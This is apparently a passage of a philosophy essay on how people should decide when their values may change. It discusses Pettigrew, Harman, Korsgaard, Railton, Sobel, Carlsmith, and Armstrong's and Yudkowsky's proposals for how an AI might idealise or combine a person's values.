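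In his review of Pettigrew's book (2021), David Strohmaier calls Pettigrew's objections to this and two other solutions serious, but suggests that readers may think higher-order utilities deserve more than three pages, especially since they come up again late in the book. This complaint is reasonable, because Pettigrew says he knows of no good reason to give higher-order preferences priority but hardly considers in his chapter what reasons someone might offer. Strohmaier and Messerli discussed two such reasons in 2023 and rejected both.

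### Well-being and stability

One of these reasons is that people tend to be better off when they satisfy preferences that they also want to have. This is plausible for the unwilling addict, but Strohmaier and Messerli doubt that it holds generally. They cite research in which parents' average life satisfaction fell and stayed below its earlier level for several years. Anne might want to be someone who prefers motherhood, become that person, and be less happy. The research is about parents in general, though, and those who had wanted to want children may have done better than average. Even so, the argument would support following higher-order preferences only when this made people better off. If Anne knew that travelling would make her happier, the argument would count against following her higher-order preference.

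Another defence of preferred values is that they are often more stable, as Pettigrew's example of temptation suggests. At 1pm he wants to spend five minutes on social media, and would rather not log on at all than stay for thirty. But he knows that once he has logged on, he will want to stay for thirty minutes, and that he will regret it as soon as he logs off. If at 1:05, while scrolling, he wishes he wanted to stop, most of us would side with this wish, partly because it agrees with what he wanted at 1pm and will want again at 1:31.

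But sometimes the first-order preference is the stable one. A man has loved long dinners with his family for thirty years. Every January he wishes he cared about running instead, and by mid-February he has forgotten the wish. If stability is what matters, he should keep having the dinners.

Stability also can't decide the adoption case in advance. If the man adopted, he might be glad to have parental values for the rest of his life, and if he didn't, he might be just as settled in being childless. Even when one side's values are more stable, that may not be a good reason to follow them, since people can be cruel all their lives. Stability seems most useful in cases like the social media one, where the competing preference will be gone in half an hour and the person has no reason to think they have learned anything from it.

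### Information and identification

A better defence is that people's preferred values may reflect things they have learned. This seems true of Giang, whose good opinion of Gail's balance is better informed than his impatience with jokes. But the reader of spy fiction might have read two hundred spy novels and know exactly what he enjoys in them, and want to love Handel only because clever people seem to. His lower-level preference would then be better informed, and he would have reason to trust it.

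Higher-order preferences may still have an advantage because they take the lower ones into account. When Giang wishes he were less severe, he is thinking about his severity, but he can be severe without thinking about this wish at all. This is a good reason to listen to his wish if he has considered both his severity and the alternative, but people can want different values without considering anything. The man who thinks of running every January may never have asked himself what he would lose by skipping the dinners. Someone else might prefer long dinners after trying a year of running and thinking hard about both.

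Pettigrew accepts that reflection can remove faults in a person's preferences. If Giang preferred reading to documentaries, documentaries to banter, and banter to reading, he might notice the circle and correct it. But Pettigrew doubts that it makes sense to say reflection improves values that are already rational. The new values will usually look worse when judged by the old ones, and they will look better when judged by themselves.

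This is a problem for anyone who thinks values can't be mistaken. Those who think values can be mistaken will say that reflection improves them if it makes them fit the merits of things more closely, regardless of what the old or new values imply. On either view, people can learn what it is like to live by certain values, as Giang has begun to do by watching Gail. What he learns might change his wish, his contempt for jokes, or both.

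People may also identify more closely with their preferred values, as the unwilling addict does on Frankfurt's early account. Similarly, the second reason Strohmaier and Messerli discuss is that only higher-order preferences reflect who we want to be and what we consider meaningful. They reply that Anne might become a mother because of such a preference and then find her duties as a parent meaningless. But this shows only that she could be wrong about how motherhood would turn out. Her preference could still have expressed what she considered meaningful when she chose.

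A more serious difficulty is that people can identify with either their current values or their preferred ones. Unlike the addict, the reader of spy fiction may feel that his tastes are his own, and that his wish to love Handel is left over from school, where he learned to be ashamed of those tastes. If the attitude a person identifies with should decide, he should side with his tastes.

People can also judge how their preferences change. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences*, a paper on how economists should model such cases, distinguishes someone torn between several preferences from someone whose single preference changes with experience. It points out that either may or may not identify with what is happening to them. Suppose the reader gradually began to enjoy Handel because his daughter sang in the choir. He might welcome this change because it came from listening, even though he had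 been right to reject his earlier wish to enjoy Handel.

These considerations mostly give Giang good reason to let his preferred values decide whether to see Gail on Friday, since he also seems to identify with his wish and wants her values because he thinks they are better. He would have the same reason if he had never formed a higher-order preference and had simply concluded from watching Gail that he was wrong about frivolity.

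He can be less sure that his wish will last. If he saw Gail every day and went well past her balance, the person he became would no longer share the wish and would have much more experience of frivolity.

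## Giving weight to the values one would come to hold

If Giang saw Gail every day, he would come to delight in a degree of frivolity he now finds excessive, and he would be glad he had spent the time with her. He can predict this, so he has to decide whether his future approval counts in favour of the change.

It would be odd if later values never counted. Pettigrew describes Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a theme park when he is ninety for an extra £50 this month. Erik would enjoy the trip enormously now but probably not at ninety, so it would be silly to buy it on the grounds that he likes rollercoasters today. But his values may not really change. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew discusses the view that someone who prefers rollercoasters at twenty and steam trains at ninety has wanted physical pleasure all along and gets it from different things. Giang's case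 is different because he already knows he could enjoy joking but still thinks it is a waste of time.

### Being glad afterwards

People often decide by asking which option they will be glad they chose. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Elizabeth Harman (2009) examines when this is a good way to decide. It seems fine when someone is choosing between going for a run and watching a film, and knows she will be glad if she runs.

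Giving weight to the values one would come to hold seems much worse in the case of Deborah, one of Pettigrew's characters. Deborah has decided to have a baby, but she has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the virus and the risk will be gone, but she will have a different child. If she doesn't wait, she will most likely love her child so much that she would not swap that child for any other. She would then probably be glad she hadn't waited, but she should still wait.

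Harman points out that in such cases a later preference can be reasonable without showing that the earlier choice was right. A mother's love gives her a good reason to prefer her own child to a healthier one who never existed. But Deborah doesn't love either child yet when she makes her choice, so she doesn't have that reason.

Pettigrew finds two other faults in Deborah's reasoning. The first is that it ignores her present values. She would be just as glad if she waited, so her future feelings are evenly balanced, and her present preference for a child without the illness breaks the tie. This gives the right answer, but perhaps for the wrong reason. If Deborah didn't mind now which child she had, her present values would be evenly balanced too, and this argument would give her no reason to wait. Most of us would think she still had one, because one child could expect a full life and the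 other could not.

The second fault is that the reasoning makes the wrong comparison. Pettigrew imagines a cafeteria with two menus. The first is a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, followed by lemon sorbet. The second is a pill that makes you hate lemon sorbet and hate dark chocolate ice cream slightly less, followed by dark chocolate ice cream. After either pill, you would prefer the ice cream to the sorbet. But you should obviously choose the first menu, because you would then be eating something you loved rather than something you hated. The right comparison is between how much you would like the sorbet after the first pill and how much you would like the ice cream after the second.

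Pettigrew concludes that "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning is always mistaken, even about going for a run. This seems too harsh. Someone who expects to be glad she went for a run is usually predicting that it will be better than it seems beforehand. Her future gladness is useful information about what would satisfy the values she already has.

Regret raises the same problem. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, has been thinking about a novel for five years. It would meet her present literary standards, but writing it would raise them above the level of the book. If she writes it, she will wish she hadn't. If she doesn't, she will keep her present standards and wish she had. Her regret doesn't settle which she should choose, because in both cases she would be comparing the life she has with the one she gave up. On Pettigrew's view, she should consider how much she values each option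 now. She should then compare how much she would value having written the book if she had with how much she would value not having written it if she hadn't.

Cheragh could also see her higher standards as something that writing would teach her. Her later disappointment would then be a discovery about the novel, and she might trust that later judgment more than her present opinion. But she could only make the discovery by writing the book.

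### Changes that produce their own approval

In *Transformative Experience*, L. A. Paul asks readers to imagine that they could become vampires with one painless bite. The change would be permanent. Friends who have already become vampires say they love their new lives, and that no human can understand what being a vampire is like.

The friends' approval would be good evidence if people approved only when a vampire's life really was better. But the bite changes what they value, so it might make anyone approve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that you think there is a 50 per cent chance that vampires have good lives. If the bite makes everyone glad, whether or not their new life is good, then hearing that a friend is glad should leave you at 50 per cent, and hearing it from a hundred more friends wouldn't help. But suppose 90 per cent of vampires would be glad if the life was good, and only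 30 per cent if it was not. Your probability that the life is good should then rise to

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 ÷ 0.6 = 0.75

The gang recruit's pride in his new hardness is like the first case, so it is weak evidence that hardness is worth having. Gail's company is probably more like the second case. Many people tire of the jokes after a year with lively friends, so if Giang would still be glad after a year, that deserves some weight.

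### Whether a change of values is learning

Some philosophers go further and treat every change of values as a change of opinion about what is objectively valuable. Pettigrew calls them objectivists and says Ralph Wedgwood defends something like this view. New parents sometimes talk this way, as when they say holding their baby taught them the importance of family. On this view, the utility someone gives an outcome is an average of the values it might objectively have, weighted by how likely they think each one is.

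Pettigrew illustrates the view with Effie, who is 20 and deciding whether to become a soldier. She thinks two accounts of the value of her options are equally likely to be right:

| | Probability now | Being a soldier | Being a civilian |
|---|---|---|---|
| First account | 0.5 | 9 | 5 |
| Second account | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |

Enlisting therefore has a utility of 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5 for her, and so does staying a civilian. She expects to have a firm opinion by the time she is 30, whether or not she enlists. She will be 90 per cent confident either of the first account or of the second, and each is equally likely. If she comes to favour the first, enlisting will have a utility of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2. If she comes to favour the second, it will have a utility of 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. Staying a civilian will have a utility of 5 in both cases, because it is worth 5 on both accounts. (Pettigrew's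 2018 draft gives 1.8 and 8.2 for this too, which doesn't follow from his assumptions.)

Effie now scores enlisting at 5, which is also the average of 8.2 and 1.8, the scores she might give it later. Her present and later values therefore lead to the same result, so she doesn't have to choose between them. But if the army would still take her at 30, and she would lose nothing by waiting, she should wait. She could then enlist if that scored 8.2 and stay a civilian otherwise, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 8.2 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.6 on average.

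Effie's present and later values agree because her beliefs satisfy the Reflection Principle, which comes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. It requires a person's present confidence in something to equal the average of the levels of confidence they might have later, weighted by how likely each one is. In symbols, let P(X) be your present confidence in X, let P₁(X), P₂(X) and so on be the levels you might have at some later time, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be your present probabilities of ending up with each. Then

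P(X) = p₁ × P₁(X) + p₂ × P₂(X) + …

If you are sure that tomorrow you will be either 60 or 70 per cent confident of rain on Saturday, and you think each equally likely, you should be 65 per cent confident now.

The principle is plausible only when we will know more later. Pettigrew imagines having just eaten magic mushrooms and knowing that in ten minutes he will be very confident that he is floating in outer space. This gives him no reason to believe it now. We might therefore limit the principle to later opinions that are rational and that we will reach rationally.

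Even that is too strong, because two people can sometimes reach different conclusions from the same evidence without either being irrational. Franklin, another of Pettigrew's characters, prefers to support health charities but knows that by retirement he will prefer educational ones. He thinks both preferences are reasonable and doesn't expect to learn anything that favours the second, so he has no obvious reason to switch now.

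A later opinion can also be good evidence even when you should not adopt it. Pettigrew borrows an example from Titelbaum and Kopec in which ten people reason about the same evidence. On every question, nine reach the right answer and one reaches the opposite answer, but nobody can predict who will be wrong. If you conclude that a claim is true, you should be 90 per cent confident of it. Suppose you then ask one of the others at random, and she has concluded that it is false. The chance that you were right and asked the one person who was wrong was 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1, and the chance that you were wrong was also 0.1. You should therefore now be 50 per cent confident of the claim, even though she is only 10 per cent confident of it. Pettigrew points out that the other nine could be your own future selves.

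How much people should defer to their later selves therefore depends on how likely those selves are to be right, and people can be biased about this. Fernando wants to commit now to giving a tenth of his pension to effective charities, but he expects that when he retires he will want to give the money to his children. Pettigrew suggests that an objectivist would call the later preference irrational and let Fernando ignore it. The objectivist may be right, but Fernando can't infer that the preference is irrational just from disagreeing with his older self, who might know more about what his children need.

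Pettigrew rejects objectivism because it requires too many objective facts. He accepts that the end of the world is objectively worse than a scratched finger, but objectivism also requires a fact about whether studying physics is better than playing in a band, and by exactly how much. This is a good objection to treating every change of values as learning, but we can still treat some of them that way. Giang might learn from Gail that jokes can be kind and clever, and then drift into liking them more than Gail does. He would have reason to trust the first change more than the second.

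### Averaging past, present and future values

For changes in values that are not a form of learning, Pettigrew proposes the Aggregate Utility Solution. He compares a person to a group made up of the person's past, present and future selves. Someone deciding for a group can fairly use her own beliefs, once she has taken the others' opinions into account as evidence, because they all want their beliefs to be true. But the others could complain if she used only her own values.

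On Pettigrew's proposal, a person should take the utility that each self gives an option, multiply it by a weight for that self, and add up the results. If U₀, U₁ and U₂ are the past, present and future utilities and the weights w₀, w₁ and w₂ add up to 1, the score for an act a is

w₀ × U₀(a) + w₁ × U₁(a) + w₂ × U₂(a)

Here U₂ represents the values the person would have after doing act a, so it can differ between acts. The weights represent how much each self should count, whereas in the rule that follows higher-order preferences they represent how much the person wants to have each set of values.

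Take Aneri, who is choosing between the police and a job as a conservation officer. Pettigrew gives these utilities:

| | Aneri now | Aneri later, if she takes this job |
|---|---|---|
| Police | 3 | 10 |
| Conservation | 5 | 5 |

If she ignores her past self and gives her present self weight w and her future self weight 1 − w, the police job scores 3w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 7w, and the conservation job scores 5. She should join the police if w is less than 5/7, or about 0.71. With equal weights of 0.5, the police job wins by 6.5 to 5. As a police officer she would give the conservation job only 1, but that score doesn't enter the calculation, because she wouldn't be doing the conservation job.

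The result depends heavily on the 10. When Pettigrew first describes Aneri, he says police work would suit her later values only very slightly better than conservation suits her present ones. If we replace the 10 with a 6 to match, the police job scores 6 − 3w, and she should join only if w is less than 1/3. With equal weights, she should now choose conservation.

The comparison with a group is also less convincing for selves who may never exist. If Aneri takes the conservation job, her police officer self will never exist to complain that her values were ignored. If she joins the police, that self will exist and be content. So it is hard to see whom Aneri would treat unfairly by following her present values and taking the conservation job.

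### Comparing scores and adding them up

The proposal also requires Aneri to compare her present scores with her later ones. Rules that give weight to preferred values already had this difficulty, but they needed only a common unit, while Pettigrew's rule also needs a common zero. Subtracting 6 from every score Aneri would give as a police officer doesn't change the values those scores represent. It puts the police job at 4 and the conservation job at −5. But the police job's overall score would then be 3w + 4(1 − w), which is below 5 whatever the weights are. The subtraction lowers only the police job's overall score, because only that job would give her a police officer's values.

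In *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, Randell (2023) objects to Pettigrew's method of measuring utilities by the risks a person would take. The method assumes that a chance of something is valuable only because of what it might lead to. But for many mountaineers, the danger is part of what makes a climb worth doing, and a climb without risk would be a different experience. Randell thinks some life changes are similar. A new teacher risks becoming as jaded as her colleagues, and may later be proud that she didn't. The objection seems strongest for people who value a change partly as a test of themselves, and it doesn't obviously apply to Aneri.

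Another problem is that the rule's answer can depend on how much detail goes into the description of a choice. Pettigrew credits this objection to Hild and gives an example in which Maura and Noni might go to see a film called *Washington*, which is either a biography of the president or a drama set in the city. Maura would give the biography 3 and the drama −5, and she is 75 per cent confident that it is the biography, so the trip scores 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−5) = 1 for her. Noni has the opposite tastes and the opposite opinion, so the trip scores 1 for her too. They both give 0 to staying at home. If they average their scores for the trip, they should go. But if they first average their scores for each kind of film, each kind gets (3 − 5) ÷ 2 = −1, so they should stay at home.

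The same thing could happen to one person who gradually turned from Maura into Noni. Pettigrew's answer is to describe the outcomes in enough detail that none of the person's selves would care about any further detail. Here that means treating the two kinds of film as separate outcomes, so the person should stay at home. This is a sensible way to decide which answer to use, but someone about to become a parent could hardly list everything they might one day care about.

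But the problem may be less common than Pettigrew thinks. His draft tries to show that it affects a man deciding whether to adopt a child called Sophie. Adopting scores 2 when the man considers it as a whole, but 0 when he considers separately the possibilities that she turns out to be an introvert or an extrovert. The 0 depends on a one in three chance that he will become certain of something false about her, which the example's other assumptions rule out. With the probabilities corrected, adopting scores 2 both ways. If the weights are fixed, the problem seems to arise only for someone like the person who turns into Noni, whose beliefs change without their learning anything.

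### Choosing the weights

Pettigrew shows that giving equal weight to the values of one's past, present and future selves can have terrible results, even though it may seem the fairest choice. Suppose someone in an oppressive society can either campaign against the oppression or train herself to approve of it. With invented numbers, campaigning scores 6 for each of her three selves, an average of 6. Training herself to approve scores 4 for her past and present selves but 12 for her future self, an average of about 6.7. Equal weighting therefore implies that she should learn to approve of the oppression, even though she could have reduced it.

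To avoid this, Pettigrew suggests giving less weight to selves whose values are further from the person's present ones. He takes this idea partly from Parfit's case of the Russian nobleman who tries to bind his older self. It would also explain why Fernando can commit himself to the donation however strongly his older self would object, since a stronger objection would mean that self's values were further from his present ones and so had less weight.

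But this protects bad values as well as good ones. In her *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, Susanne Burri imagines Fernanda, who would like to spend a tenth of her retirement savings on quirky portraits but knows that once retired she will prefer to give the money to charity. If Fernanda gives less weight to her older self because its values are different, she should commit herself to the portraits. Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably give her older self more weight because its values are morally better. Pettigrew's theory allows this, since it requires only that the weights add up to 1. He presents his advice about choosing them as incomplete, and Burri concludes that the theory gives people limited practical help.

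The lack of guidance seems to be only part of the problem. The campaigner, Fernando and Fernanda all get the right answer if they give more weight to better values, while equal weights or weights that favour similar values give at least one of them the wrong answer. But averaging adds little once someone knows which values are better. It is most useful to someone who has no view about that, as may be true of Aneri, and then it is hard to say what the weights should be.

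### How a life feels to the person living it

In *Prudence for changing selves*, Krister Bykvist (2006) discusses someone who would prefer to be unmarried if she married, and would prefer to be married if she stayed single. He asks which choice is prudent, meaning best for the person herself. He argues that only how she would feel about each life while living it matters. Suppose that if she married, she would rate marriage 6 and single life 8, and that if she stayed single, she would rate single life 3 and marriage 5. Only the 6 and the 3 count, so she should marry, although she will sometimes wish she hadn't.

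Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, argues that it is incoherent to say both that preferences determine what is better for someone and that desires determine what is good for them. Suppose a man would prefer being single whether or not he married. If he married, he would like his life but think he would have liked being single more. If he stayed single, he would dislike his life but dislike the idea of marriage even more. His preferences make single life better for him, but how he would feel about the life he had makes marriage good for him and single life bad. A bad life can't be better than a good one. As in the cafeteria case, it seems right to ignore what the man would think of the life he didn't have.

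This approach avoids choosing weights, but it still requires us to compare the feelings of different possible selves. It also doesn't discount approval that the change itself produces. If the bite would make you love being a vampire, then on this approach it would be prudent to accept it, even if nothing about a vampire's life impressed you now. That may be acceptable for prudence, since someone who loves their life is doing well in one important way. But it doesn't tell us what to do when our values are about something other than our own lives. Gandhi might be content after taking the murder pill, but he refuses it because of the people he would kill.

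Whether Giang should see Gail weekly or daily therefore depends on why he wants to change. If he only wants to enjoy his life more, he should see her daily, provided he would enjoy that life more. But if he wants her values because he thinks she gives frivolity the weight it deserves, his later delight matters only as evidence that frivolity deserves even more weight. He would then need to know whether he had found more in the jokes or had just got used to them.

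## What reflective endorsement can show

Giang could try to find out by asking why he used to dismiss his friends' jokes and why he now enjoyed them, and then keeping whichever attitude he still approved of. Reflective endorsement means approving of one's own values after examining them, and many philosophers think it justifies those values. The idea appeals especially to people who doubt that values can be true or false, because it lets them criticise a person's values without comparing those values to anything outside that person.

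### Korsgaard's test

Christine Korsgaard developed one of the best-known versions of this idea in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She starts from the claim that people, unlike other animals, can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. A hungry person, for example, can ask whether the desire for food is a reason to eat. Korsgaard thinks that someone who has asked this question can't go on without an answer, and that the desire gives them a reason if it survives this examination.

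Her standard for surviving reflection comes from Kant. You combine the action you are inclined to take with its purpose, and ask whether you could will that combination as a law. She illustrates this with an example from Plato. I could keep my own weapon because I want it, refuse to return yours because I want it, or refuse to return yours because you have gone mad and might hurt someone. Only the second fails the test. It shares its purpose with the first and its action with the third, so the fault must be in how the action and the purpose fit together.

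Which laws people can will also depends on their practical identities, the descriptions under which they value themselves, such as "parent" or "citizen". A knight who values himself for his reputation may conclude that he has to duel a man who insulted him. Korsgaard accepts that this makes reasons partly relative to how people see themselves, but she argues that this relativity has a limit. People need some practical identity to act at all, and they need one because they are human. Anyone who acts for reasons therefore has to value their own humanity. She doesn't think consistency alone forces them to value other people's humanity, so she argues separately that reasons, like the meanings of words, can't be private.

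In the same volume, Nagel (1996), in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, asks how the reflecting person determines what the reasons are. If Giang endorses his love of serious books because he sees that the books are good, their merits seem to justify it, and reflection is only how he noticed them. Korsgaard disagrees because she thinks nothing is a reason until someone endorses it, so Giang can't be recognizing reasons that already existed.

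### Values people hold and values they lack

Korsgaard's test works best on motives that a person already has. Suppose Giang wants to stay at home on Friday because his book is worth reading. He could will that as a law, so he has a reason to stay. If he noticed that he really wanted to stay at home to show his friends how little he thought of them, the motive might fail the test and he would have to reject it, but rejecting it would not make him like their jokes any more.

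Giang can also test motives he doesn't have. Gail jokes with her friends because they all enjoy it, and he could will that as a law. He could also will reading the Icelandic sagas for their dialogue, or running for the sense of control. Far more motives pass this test than anyone could acquire, so passing shows that a motive would be acceptable, not that Giang should try to acquire it.

A defender of Korsgaard could reply that Giang does have one relevant motive, his wish for Gail's balance. Giang could ask whether he can will seeing more of her in order to give frivolity more weight. He surely can, so the test gives him a reason to see her. This seems right, but staying at home to read also passed, and the test doesn't show which reason is stronger. A man who planned to spend more time with a stern uncle in order to become more severe would pass too. So Giang can't learn from the test whether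 Gail's balance is better than his own.

Bernard Williams, whom Korsgaard discusses, used a form of reflective endorsement that does apply to values people lack. He suggested asking whether living by a set of values makes for a good human life. People who encounter another culture may ask this about their own values and lose confidence in them, even if they never decide those values were false. Giang has been doing something similar by watching how Gail lives. But people with different values may disagree about which lives are going well.

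### Three value systems that rate one another

Suppose Oskar values an open-minded life, in which he tries things and changes his opinions. Call this value system A. He admires people who live by strict self-discipline, which is B, and he thinks badly of complete obedience to a religious order, which is C. But people with B tend to admire the order's members for their commitment. The members themselves miss their freedom and would most like to be open-minded. With invented numbers, here is how someone with each system rates all three:

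| | Rating of A | Rating of B | Rating of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with A | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Someone with B | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Someone with C | 9 | 4 | 5 |

If Oskar always adopts the system he currently rates highest, he will go from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. He will approve of every change but never settle on one system.

Now suppose the order teaches its members that no life could be better than theirs, so that someone with C rates C at 10. Oskar will go from A to B to C and stay there. He ends up with the system he originally rated lowest, though he approved of each change before he made it.

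The two versions differ only in how highly members of the order rate their own way of life. That difference was enough to make Oskar stay, but it isn't evidence that C is better than before, because he acquired this approval by joining. People with different systems can also each approve of their own. If someone with B also rated B at 10, Oskar would stop at B, and he and the members of the order would each think their own values were the best. They can't both be right if there is a fact about which system is better.

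Oskar's approval of each step doesn't amount to approval of the result, because he judges each step by different values. When he had A, he approved of moving to B, but he would have been appalled by the move from B to C. Gandhi's series of pills works the same way. If Oskar had foreseen both moves, he would have compared staying at A, which he rated 5, with ending at C, which he rated 2, and stayed.

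He could also require every change to be an improvement both by his original values and by the ones he has at the time. He would then go from A to B and stop, because by his original ratings C is much worse than B. But the result depends heavily on where a person starts. With the ratings in the table, someone who started with B would move to C and stop, and someone who started with C would move to A and stop. The rule also gives the original values a veto, which is good only if they are decent. The gang recruit, for example, would use his original values to block the return of pity.

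None of this shows that C is bad. Oskar knew little about the order when he rated it 2, and he may have learned something important from living with self-discipline. The ratings show what he approved of at each stage, but we would need to know why they changed to tell whether he was getting closer to the truth.

Korsgaard could object to C itself. In her view, people can be bound only by the authority of their own minds, so an order that demanded complete obedience and discouraged reflection would deny its members something they have to value. This objection might rule out C, but it wouldn't help Oskar choose between A and B, or help Giang choose between his own balance and Gail's.

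### Combining values by mutual endorsement

Oskar could combine the systems instead of moving from one to another. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, Stuart Armstrong describes a way of combining one person's conflicting values. The method is meant to let an AI work out a consistent set of goals for the person, and he wants it to be adequate rather than elegant. The result shouldn't be disastrous by the person's current values, and a strong value should keep a strong influence unless other values strongly oppose it.

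Each value starts with a weight for how firmly the person holds it. The person's values can also count for or against one another, as when someone who values self-discipline thinks they should care less about bacon. Armstrong sets every value's endorsement of itself to zero. He then puts the values in some order and gives each one a new weight:

new weight = starting weight + the sum of (new weight of each earlier value × how strongly it endorses this one)

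If the total is below zero, it becomes zero, so other values can cancel a value but can't turn it into its opposite. For example, if someone thinks they shouldn't worry about being slim, that doesn't mean they want to be fat. Finally, Armstrong averages the results over every possible order.

He applies this to single values, but the arithmetic also works for Oskar's three systems. Suppose A has a starting weight of 1, B and C have 0, and we divide the ratings in the table by ten to get the endorsements. In the order A, B, C, B gets 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, and C gets 1 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76. The six orders give:

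| Order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 0.8 | 0.76 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0.88 | 0.2 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 0.41 | 0.19 |

Oskar would remain mostly open-minded, with a fair amount of self-discipline and a little obedience. The result is the same whether the order's members rate C at 5 or at 10, because self-endorsement doesn't count. This is an advantage over always adopting the favourite.

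But the weights depend on which rating counts as neutral. Here a rating of 2 out of 10 gives C some support, even though it sounds like disapproval. If we treat 5 as neutral, so that lower ratings count against a system, B's average falls to 0.15 and C gets nothing. Pettigrew's proposals had a similar problem with scales that have no natural zero.

Some values also can't be mixed with others. A person who obeys the order about an eighth of the time is not living by complete obedience. Armstrong's own example is a total utilitarian, who wants to maximise everyone's total well-being and may value the theory's simplicity so much that 99.99 per cent of it seems far worse than all of it. He also expects that some people will reject whatever values the AI attributes to them, because they don't like being told what they want.

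### Ideal advisers

Armstrong's starting weights come from people as they are, and people make mistakes. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they would make each other unhappy. Many philosophers have therefore relied on idealised values, the values someone would have under better conditions, such as full information and careful thought.

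But the example of the angry squash player showed that what an improved version of someone would do can be wrong for the actual person. The usual solution is to ask what that version would want for the actual person. In 1995 Connie Rosati named such theories ideal adviser theories.

In 1986 Peter Railton identified a person's good with "what he would want himself to want" if he had full and vivid information and made no mistakes in reasoning. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids instead. Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) similarly argues that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. Smith also claims that fully rational people would all agree about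 what someone in a given situation should do. Railton's account doesn't depend on such agreement, since what is good for Lonnie may not be good for anyone else.

These theories cover values a person lacks more fully than Korsgaard's test does. A fully informed Giang would know what Gail enjoys in a joke and might want the actual Giang to enjoy it too.

Rosati doubted that anyone could be informed in this way. What people take in depends on what they are like, and someone may need to share a person's personality to appreciate that person's life from the inside. Giang's adviser would have to know what it is like both to find jokes tedious and to love them. Sobel raised a related problem in 1994. Nobody could know at first hand what all their possible first kisses would be like, because after one, the others would no longer be first kisses.

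We could imagine an adviser who lives every possible life in turn, forgets each one before the next, and regains all the memories at the end. As an article crazy88 co-wrote explains, Sobel argued that remembering a life isn't the same as living it, and that recovering so many memories might drive the adviser insane. Someone who had known the best possible lives might also think the actual person would be better off dead. And since the adviser's outlook would change over time, there would really be many advisers, who might disagree.

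A defender could say that the adviser needn't be perfect. If Giang had spent a year with Gail, he would be better able to advise his present self than he is now, even without knowing every possible life. That is enough if he only wants advice. But on Railton's theory, the adviser's wishes are what make something good for Giang, so if different advisers would want different things, the defender has to explain which one counts.

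### Why idealise at all

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, presents a more basic challenge, which Sobel explains using Enoch's comparison with a watch. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check that your watch has a good battery, because the time doesn't depend on what your watch shows. If whatever the watch showed were the right time, you would have no reason to check. Similarly, Enoch thinks that improving people's desires makes sense if we are trying to find out what is valuable, but is much harder to justify if their desires are what make things valuable.

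Sobel answers that information about an option helps people form a desire for the option as it really is. A woman who longs to marry her sweetheart but has a false picture of the marriage doesn't, in a sense, want the marriage she would get. He compares this with an ice cream tasting, where the organisers make sure that the tasters have clean palates. The organisers only want the tasters to know what each flavour is like, so they don't need to believe that one flavour is objectively best. Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

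Sobel's answer seems good, but it fits some of his own examples better than it fits Giang's case. Someone who has never tried pineapple might love it at the first bite, with the tastes they already have. Giang has heard plenty of jokes and already knows that he could enjoy joining in. A year with Gail would teach him more about banter, but it would also change his taste for it. Sobel's answer gives us a reason to consult a better-informed Giang, but not obviously one whose taste has changed, and Giang may not be able to get all the information without changing his taste.

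His answer also doesn't support improvements that go beyond information, such as making people calmer, more consistent or more like the people they want to be. Eliezer Yudkowsky included the last of these in 2004, when he proposed that an advanced AI should act on what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster and "were more the people we wished we were". He called these hypothetical wishes our coherent extrapolated volition.

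That phrase makes people's preferred values part of the idealisation. The idealised Giang would start with something like Gail's balance, so it would be no surprise if he recommended it. The idealised version of Pettigrew's reader of spy fiction would love Handel, and his recommendation would come from the snobbery that the reader despises in himself. The order of the improvements could matter too. If the reader learned more about himself first, he might stop wishing to love Handel, and the idealisation would not change his tastes.

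### Choosing an idealisation

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was once inclined to accept such a view, argues that there are many ways to idealise a person, which may lead to different values, and that choosing between them requires attitudes with no special authority. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being shows him its ideal world, full of light bouncing between tiny machines. It can't explain the appeal, except to say it is a bit like happiness. If Carlsmith could create either this world or one of happy puppies, should he defer to the being because he would agree with it if he knew as much?

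He also describes a novel that contains no false statements but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would have this effect on her. Her idealised self will think the novel opened her eyes if she has read it, and will think it is a kind of brainwashing if she hasn't. So we can't ask her idealised self whether the idealisation should include reading the novel, because her answer depends on whether it already does.

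Carlsmith considers three ways to choose an idealisation. The first is to look for one that is best regardless of the person's attitudes. Full information is the most promising candidate, but people who think that facts can't tell them what to value should not expect more facts to resolve conflicts between their values. The order in which someone learns things may also affect which values they end up with. Presentation can matter a lot too. In Armstrong's example, a person with no opinion about liposuction might oppose it after hearing that lazy people use it to cheat, but approve of it after hearing that efficient people use it to save effort. Armstrong would average over the opinions the person might form without undue influence, though he admits that he still has to define undue influence.

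The second way is to use the idealisation that the person currently favours. But people may be torn about this too, and it isn't clear why their opinions about procedures should outrank everything else they care about. Suppose a father thinks he should accept whatever values he would have after ten years of calm reflection, and then learns that he would stop caring about his children. He could reasonably decide that the procedure was flawed.

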